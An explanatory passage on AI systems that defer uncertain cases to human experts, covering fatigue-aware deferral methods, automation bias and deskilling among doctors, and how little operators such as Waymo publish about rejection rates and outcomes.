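Suppose a tumour detector labels a patch with 80% confidence. It should defer to a pathologist who is right 90% of the time on such patches, but keep its own label if fatigue has lowered the pathologist's accuracy to 75%.

Mou and colleagues train a network to estimate the expert's current reliability from the order of the cases and from feedback on earlier deferred ones. In an experiment with chest X-rays, the combined system reached an AUROC of about 0.837, compared with 0.792 for a method that ignores time. The researchers simulated the radiologist, exaggerating a fatigue pattern from a real study to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the gain in a real clinic would probably be smaller.

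Another experiment replayed the real answers of three people who had labelled small photographs. Accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the smallest gain could be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from learning when each person usually got worse. In simulations with the same people, removing all feedback lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when a person departed from the usual pattern, but the system gets feedback only on deferred cases. If it stops deferring to a tired expert, it can't detect that the expert has recovered.

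In that experiment, the expert's fatigue depends on time, not on how many cases the system defers. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models fatigue that depends on the number of deferred cases. Its method, FALCON, is a constrained Markov decision process whose state includes how many cases the person has already handled, so each deferral affects the person's accuracy on later cases. Upper and lower limits control how many cases the person receives.

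They simulated people whose accuracy first rises as they settle into the work and then falls as they tire. The table shows accuracy on a set of photographs, averaged over different shares of cases left to the classifier. Each method was trained and tested on the same pattern of fatigue.

| Simulated person | FALCON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| Normal fatigue | 76.9% | 73.1% |
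| Rapid fatigue | 72.4% | 67.4% |

FALCON's advantage grows with fatigue, as one would expect if it saves the person for the cases where they help most. It also beat the other methods when the simulated person followed a real fatigue curve, in which radiologists' correct recall rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. But the simulation treats every case as equally tiring and equally hard for the person, and it doesn't allow for breaks.

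In both experiments, the person changes while the images keep coming from the same distribution. After a real shift, the person and the images would probably change together. A new scanner, for example, would increase rejections and tire the pathologists, who may also be less accurate on the unfamiliar images. A controller that assumes the pathologists are reliable would then send them more cases just as they become less able to handle them.

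### Over-reliance and loss of skill

Reviewers may also trust a model too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82% of scans when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. A system that shows its tentative answer along with a rejected case could therefore lead the reviewer to make the error it abstained to avoid. Hiding the answer until the reviewer has decided would prevent this, but would also withhold any useful information in the answer.

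Long-term use may also weaken skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI that points out polyps. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

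This was a retrospective observational study, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop. The AI also assisted with whole examinations instead of abstaining on some. Doctors who receive only rejected cases would still practice on difficult ones but would see few ordinary cases to compare them with. It is still unknown whether their skills would improve or decline.

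### What operators don't publish

Senator Markey's office asked seven companies how often remote agents help their cars, and all seven refused to say, so the public doesn't know their rejection rates. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo also declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic during the blackout or how many remote operators it had.

Two weeks earlier, Waymo had reported in *Advice not control* (2026) that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, which provide over 400,000 rides a week. That is one agent for every 43 cars, and the fleet provides about 2,400 rides an hour. If each request took one minute, the agents could answer up to 4,200 an hour, or 1.8 per ride. The figures are therefore compatible with anything from hardly any requests to more than one per ride.

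Even a published rate would need careful definition. California's regulator counts stops of two minutes or more in which the car can't proceed without help. Waymo objects that it sometimes takes an expert review of the stop to tell whether the help was necessary. Any rejection rate has the same problem, because needless and justified rejections look alike until someone checks what the model would have answered.

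The outcomes of rejected cases are missing too. For the blackout, Waymo reported how the stops ended but not how many of the agents' answers were right. The sepsis study counted alerts but not the patients whose treatment improved because of them. To judge whether abstention helped, an operator would need to record, for every rejected case, the model's withheld answer, the waiting time, the reviewer's decision and the eventual outcome. It would also need to break the results down by group, since rejection can affect groups unequally, and check a random sample of the answers the system did give.
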